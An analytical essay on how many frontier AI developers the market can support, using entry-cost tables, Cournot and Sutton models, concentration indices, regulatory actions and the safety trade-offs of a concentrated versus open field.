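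Some people in the industry think capital is already the main constraint. The Information takes this view in an article about a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, which all borrow heavily to build data centres. These companies do have trouble raising capital, and that can affect developers too. Anthropic may cancel a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda after Lambda missed a lease deadline, and up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. Anthropic can look for other suppliers, but if lenders stop funding the smaller cloud companies, a newcomer will have to rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which sell their own models.

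### Which costs deter entry most?

By Bain's test, there is little evidence so far that any of these costs protects the leaders. OpenAI lost $20.9 billion in 2025 before interest and other financial items, and Anthropic roughly broke even in the first nine months of 2026, so neither has kept its prices above its full costs for long. The definitions by Stigler and by Baumol and his colleagues are more useful for comparing these costs. The table ranks them by how strongly each seems to deter a newcomer at the frontier, based on judgement rather than measurement.

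| Cost | Does a newcomer pay more than the leaders? | Can it recover the money? | At the frontier | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving capacity | Yes, without long contracts | Only if others want the chips | Strong | Moderate |
| Experiments | No, and less if it can copy | Hardly any | Strong | Weak |
| Final training run | No | Little after six months | Moderate | Weak |
| Financing | Usually | Depends on what it buys | Moderate | Weak |
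| Distribution | Often | No | Moderate | Strong |
| Staff | Sometimes | Salaries stop | Moderate | Weak |
| Training data | Possibly | Little | Weak | Weak |
| Customers' switching costs | Yes | No | Weak | Weak |
| Owning a data centre | No | Mostly, during a shortage | Weak | Weak |

At the frontier, serving capacity is the largest barrier to entry because it is the only large cost that is both partly sunk and higher for newcomers. The cost also rises if a newcomer's model becomes popular, because the newcomer then has to rent more chips at short notice. Experiments are a close second, and might reasonably rank first for a newcomer that has plenty of chips. The final training run ranks lower because it costs much less than the experiments.

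Most of these costs are lower for an entrant whose model is six months behind the frontier. A final training run can cost around $10 million, published research replaces many experiments, and a few racks of chips are enough to serve the model cheaply. Finding customers who will pay is harder, because others can offer an equally good model for little more than the cost of serving it.

The order at the frontier would change if the chip shortage ended. Capacity would be cheap to rent at short notice, so the leaders' contracts would no longer give them a lower price, although the leaders would have idle chips to fight a price war with. Owning a data centre would become much riskier, because an owner with a half-empty site, such as SpaceX, might find no one to rent it.

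## How many leading developers can the market support?

OpenAI is losing money and Anthropic roughly breaks even, so the market may already have more leading developers than it can support. Each new entrant takes sales from the others and pushes prices down. Once there are enough developers, another entrant can't recover its development cost. The economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition gives a simple estimate of how many developers the market can support.

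### The free-entry calculation

In Cournot's model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the firms' combined output. AI developers behave a little like this, because they reserve chips long in advance and then sell what the chips can produce.

Suppose customers spend a fixed total of S dollars a year, however many tokens that buys. If all the firms together produce Q tokens, the price of a token is S/Q. A firm that produces q tokens at a serving cost of c each makes a gross profit of

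(S/Q − c) × q

Producing more brings in extra sales but lowers the price of everything the firm sells. Its profit is highest when

(S/Q) × (1 − q/Q) = c

With n identical firms, q/Q is 1/n, so the price is c × n/(n − 1) and gross profit is 1/n of revenue. Each firm has revenue of S/n and therefore a gross profit of S/n². It can pay a yearly fixed cost of F only if S/n² is at least F, which means

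n ≤ √(S/F)

The table shows the result for a market of $100 billion a year.

| Fixed cost per firm | √(S/F) | Firms | Gross profit of each | Gross profit of each if one more entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 14.1 | 14 | $0.51 billion | $0.44 billion |
| $5 billion | 4.5 | 4 | $6.3 billion | $4.0 billion |
| $20 billion | 2.2 | 2 | $25 billion | $11 billion |

The real market is now larger than that. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that generative AI as a whole was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Anthropic was spending about $19 billion a year on research and development in the first half of 2026. With those two figures, the calculation gives three firms. With a development cost of $40 billion, it gives two.

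The number of firms can also be calculated without estimating F. When the last entrant just breaks even, the firms' combined fixed costs equal S/n, so revenue divided by total development spending equals the number of firms. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey of business spending on AI, puts revenue at $1.70 for every dollar spent on training, which implies that the market can support fewer than two developers. But developers are spending now on models for next year's larger market, so this year's ratio probably understates the number.

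### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that customers' total spending is fixed, that all firms sell the same product at the same cost, and that no firm runs out of chips, none of which is quite true.

Total spending is growing very fast. Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses' spending on using AI rose from $33 billion to $177 billion in a year. The formula can accommodate this growth, since S can be larger each year. Growth matters more if it comes from entrants bringing in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, because those entrants hurt their rivals less and more firms can survive. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found some sign of this. Every major model launch in the study coincided with growth in the whole market, and Claude's user base grew when OpenAI released a model. But the market was already growing,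 so the launches may not have been the cause.

The products aren't identical either. In this version of Cournot's model, a firm's gross margin equals its market share. Anthropic's gross margin was 85% in the first half of 2026, but no estimate puts its market share near that. Customers must see Claude as different from its rivals, or the shortage of chips must be keeping prices up. Either would let more firms cover their costs than the formula predicts.

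Tougher price competition would reduce the number of firms the market can support. The French economist Joseph Bertrand pointed out in 1883 that two firms with identical products and plenty of capacity would undercut each other until the price fell to c. Neither could then recover F, so only one could stay in business.

Going from two firms to four lowers the price customers pay much more than going from ten to 25. The price is twice the serving cost with two firms, 1.33 times with four, 1.11 times with ten and 1.04 times with 25. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) uses a similar model and also finds that most of the change comes between monopoly and a small oligopoly.

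More firms aren't always better for society. Mankiw and Whinston, in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, showed that free entry tends to produce too many firms when their products are alike, because part of each entrant's profit comes from customers it takes from others. In the $100 billion market with a fixed cost of $5 billion, a fourth firm makes a profit. It saves customers about $11.8 billion by lowering the price, but gross profits across the industry fall by $8.3 billion and the firm spends $5 billion on development, leaving society with a net loss of $1.6 billion. The result can change if the fourth firm offers something the other three don't.

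### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

If F stayed at $5 billion while the market grew from $100 billion to $10 trillion, the number of firms would rise from 4 to 44. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton explained why this often doesn't happen. In some industries, firms choose how much to spend on making their product more attractive, and a larger market makes it worth spending more. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost because competition within the industry determines its size. He studied food and drink industries in six countries. Where firms advertised heavily, the market stayed concentrated even in the largest countries.

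Cournot's model can include this. Suppose one firm offers quality u and its n − 1 rivals all offer quality v. Its gross profit is then

S × [1 − 1/(1/(n − 1) + u/v)]²

The expression in square brackets is the firm's market share, which is 1/n when u and v are equal. Now suppose that raising quality by 1% raises F by β%. Each firm keeps spending until a further 1% of quality costs as much as it brings in. If all firms choose the same quality and just break even, then

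(n − 1)²/n = β/2

Market size, S, cancels out of the equation, so a market ten times as large has the same number of firms, each spending ten times as much.

| β | Firms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2.7 | 3 |
| 4.5 | 4 |
| 6.4 | 5 |
| 16.2 | 10 |

Nobody has measured β for language models, but I can make two guesses from earlier figures. Both assume that customers value a model in proportion to the length of task it can complete, and that development cost rises in proportion to effective compute. Under the Chinchilla law, a hundredfold increase in compute roughly doubles that length, so β is about 6.6 and the market has room for five developers. In METR's older measurements, task length grew about 3.3-fold a year while effective compute grew 12-fold, which gives a β of about 2.1 and room for between two and three developers. The assumption about what customers value could easily be wrong, so I'd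 treat the range of two to five as an illustration of the mechanism rather than a forecast.

### Are development costs rising with the market?

Sutton's theory predicts that development spending will keep pace with revenue, and at OpenAI the two have grown at about the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

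*Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times as large as a year earlier, while its compute bill was 4.3 times as large. If revenue outgrew compute costs in this way across the whole industry, S/F would rise and the market could support more developers.

One year is a short test because spending lags behind the revenue that justifies it. Anthropic has since signed contracts for very large amounts of compute, and its compute bill rose faster than its revenue between the second and third quarters. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI sped up its own research. A firm that expects to fall behind unless it keeps improving its product has the incentive Sutton described.

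Frontier training fits the theory in another way, since a developer pays once for a better model and can then offer it to every customer. The fit is imperfect because developers, including small ones, can also improve answers by letting a model reason for longer, which raises c rather than F. Many customers also don't need the best model, so the escalation is strongest in work that does require it, such as difficult programming.

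### The pull towards natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. On cost alone, the market for language models qualifies, because every additional developer has to pay for its own training. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes these economies of scale and also economies of scope. One model can edit text, find errors in code and plan a holiday, so its developer can spread the training cost across many industries instead of the single industry a specialist serves.

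They argue that as training gets more expensive, a market of a given size supports fewer developers, which pushes it increasingly towards natural monopoly. They accept that the market is growing, but don't say whether it will grow faster than training costs. An earlier version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2024), linked the tendency towards concentration to the most capable models in particular.

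Korinek and Vipra compare AI with online platforms, where many companies lost money for years until most gave up and a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. A few companies come to dominate a market in this way when being ahead helps them get further ahead. Network effects gave leading social networks this advantage, because people joined the network their friends used. These effects matter much less for a chatbot, whose users gain little from one another. User data helps developers improve their models, but it isn't the main source of quality, and a lagging developer may gain more from extra data than a leader that already has plenty.

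Korinek and Vipra also thought that a developer whose models speed up its own research might get far ahead of all the others. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes this more plausible than it was when they wrote, but several leading developers have strong internal models.

A chip shortage also hinders monopoly for now, because even the developer with the best model couldn't serve everyone. Anthropic, for example, already lacks the capacity to meet its own customers' demand.

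### Evidence of rivalry

Korinek and Vipra's own account shows how quickly a lead can disappear. In September 2023, they described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. A year later, 14 companies had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes. The top model won only about 57% of comparisons with the fifth-ranked model. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, although it had funding from Elon Musk.

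Market shares have moved just as fast. According to heise online's *Changing of the guard*, OpenAI's share of large American companies' spending on models fell from 50% to 25% in two years, and by mid-2025 Anthropic led with 32%. OpenAI has since recovered some ground, with revenue growing by nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026, slightly faster than Anthropic's.

Part of that recovery came from lower prices. TNW's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* reports that OpenAI cut the price of two of its newest models after corporate customers moved some tasks to cheaper Chinese ones. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which uses payment data from Ramp's American business customers, reports that the average price per million tokens fell by 21% in October 2026. Some of that fall may have come from customers choosing cheaper models rather than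 from price cuts.

In the same data, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for AI at all. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both, which is half of the businesses that bought AI. A company that already uses both can move work from one to the other without signing a new contract.

Kharazian expects a three-way race. SpaceXAI's share of these businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in a single month, helped by a coding product and a popular agent. SpaceXAI has an enormous amount of compute, so its rise is weak evidence of what a newcomer without its own data centres could do.

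PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) argues that switching developers is harder for customers than it looks. It estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last because companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. This may be true of some large customers. But a business can have a deeply embedded coding agent and still send other work to a cheaper model, and Ramp's data fit that pattern better than lock-in.

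The market may not be able to support all the developers now competing so intensely in it. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Investors are paying for some of the competition that benefits customers, and 吕 reports that OpenAI has reduced the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. If a price war left one leading developer unable to pay for its next model, customers would have less choice than before.

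### How concentrated is the market?

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Under the US merger guidelines adopted in 2023, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

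Menlo Ventures estimates developers' shares of business spending on model APIs. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* covers worldwide revenue, and its *Global LLM Adoption Snapshot April 2026* counts monthly users. The scores below leave out the unnamed small firms. Including them would raise the scores only slightly.

| What the shares measure | Three largest | HHI | Equal-sized firms |
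|---|---|---|---|
| Business API spending, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 | 3.6 |
| Business API spending, 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 4,070 | 2.5 |
| World revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Anthropic 31%, OpenAI 29%, Google 12% | 2,070 | 4.8 |
| Monthly users, April 2026 | Meta 25%, OpenAI 21%, Google 21% | 1,630 | 6.1 |

Use is spread much more evenly among developers than revenue. Meta and Google each reach about a billion people but mostly include their assistants free with other products, while Anthropic earned the largest share of revenue with only 65 million users.

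These estimates are shaky. Counterpoint's shares imply that Anthropic earned $6.5 billion in the first quarter, but its prospectus shows $4.7 billion. Correcting this lowers the revenue score only to about 1,920, equivalent to just over five equal firms. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the rival venture capital firm a16z, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56% around the end of 2025, roughly twice Menlo's figure for that year. a16z surveyed 100 chief information officers at some of the world's largest companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*, and such companies may have been slower than start-ups to change supplier.

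How the market is defined matters even more. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* counts only start-ups, so it leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta. The two companies have somewhat more than half of You and Bye's figure for all of generative AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is an unreliable measure of market power. A firm can have a large share because its product is better, and may still be unable to raise its prices.

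### The best models and the useful ones

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. SpaceXAI and Meta have enough compute to join them, so there are three to five developers at the frontier, roughly in line with the calculations above. Around ten more, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Mistral and Amazon, are about six months behind or a little further.

The best capability is therefore much more concentrated than useful capability. Menlo Ventures estimates that open models handle 19% of businesses' AI use but receive 4% of their spending, so each unit of use brings in less than a fifth of what it does on a closed model. Businesses still pay a large premium for the leading models. Kharazian found that the top models of OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than the month before. In July, Anthropic also earned more than any competitor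 on Vercel, where customers can easily switch between models, even though its tokens cost more, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*.

That premium depends on a narrow group of customers. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% to 13.3% between June and October. Kharazian thinks such work will often go to cheaper, faster models. If most new demand is for similar work, a growing share of the market will be open to developers that aren't at the frontier.

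The market behind the frontier can support more firms because entry costs less, but its revenue is also much lower. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about $11 billion a year. If the fixed cost is $216 million, which is what Z.ai spent on research compute in the year to June 2025, the free-entry formula gives seven firms, and at $500 million it gives four. When developers release their weights, anyone can serve the same models at a lower price, so competition is closer to Bertrand than to Cournot. Some of these developers will probably need a richer parent company or a government to pay for their models.

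### What competition authorities have done

Regulators have worried more about the companies that supply developers and distribute their models than about the number of developers. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) named three risks. Companies that control chips, data or other inputs might restrict access to them, companies with large audiences might use their position to limit choice, and partnerships might extend the power of firms that are already dominant. The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

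In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to change supplier, limit other companies' access to chips and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. The study didn't find that anyone had broken the law.

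The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has raised similar concerns about AI infrastructure. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* draws on work by the OECD and the CMA to argue that AI is much closer to a concentrated oligopoly than to perfect competition at several levels, including chips, cloud computing and access to frontier models.

Regulators have acted more cautiously than these warnings suggest. The CMA examined all three partnerships that the FTC studied and decided that none qualified for a full merger review. It did treat Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry recommended that the authority investigate Amazon's and Microsoft's power in cloud computing.

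Later cases have dealt with distribution. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from signing exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, as part of the remedy for its monopoly in search. That December the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's rules keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp. Such measures could help a newcomer with a good model reach customers.

Korinek and Vipra go further, suggesting wider access to training data, stronger powers to stop acquisitions before they happen, and common technical standards so that customers can switch more easily. They also suggest making developers disclose how their models work, which would reduce the cost of experiments for everyone else. But disclosure would weaken the reward for doing the experiments and could help people build dangerous systems. None of these measures removes the underlying limit on the number of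 leading developers. If Sutton's mechanism is at work and a regulator split a leading developer in two, the halves would probably compete by spending more on training until one fell behind.

### Few developers or many?

People who care most about safety have good reasons to prefer a small number of developers. A government can inspect three companies much more thoroughly than thirty. Assessing each developer as thoroughly as METR assessed Anthropic would take one person about a year and a half for three developers and 16 years for thirty. An agreement to slow down would also need fewer signatures. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it won't slow frontier development on its own and that most measures to slow it have to apply to the whole industry.

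Korinek and Vipra warn that competition may also tempt developers to cut corners on safety research, and argue that if AI becomes dangerous enough, governments will have to give up some competition to keep people safe. But only a monopoly or a binding agreement would remove the pressure to cut corners. Reducing the field to two or three developers would leave them still competing, and might make each more afraid of the others.

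The first argument against concentration is that it could give a few companies too much power. If AI eventually did most of the work in an economy, the market for models would be nearly the whole economy, and Korinek and Vipra think the companies that controlled it would gain unprecedented influence over politics as well as business. A few people can also control a company, and Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that a special class of share will let its founders largely run it indefinitely. A government that relied on two or three developers for its own work might also struggle to regulate them, because it couldn't easily do without them.

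*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* points out that concentrated markets produce larger profits, which a government could tax to spread the benefits of automation. More competition would instead give customers some of that money through lower prices, but people who buy little AI would gain less. However, the government would have to collect the tax from companies whose political influence grows with their profits.

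Cheap entry spreads power and lowers prices. A hospital or a small country can adapt an open-weight model and keep running it even if an American company changes its terms. A criminal can also remove the model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading developers' models at hacking, so oversight of those developers provides little time before others can do the same things.

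Pilz and colleagues argue that society should use that time to prepare. For example, software companies could use the best models to find and repair weaknesses before cheaper models can exploit them. This works better against hacking than against biological weapons, because a company can send out a software update overnight but a new vaccine takes far longer. The case for limiting who can build or download a model is much stronger for models with the most dangerous capabilities than for models that summarise documents or answer customers.
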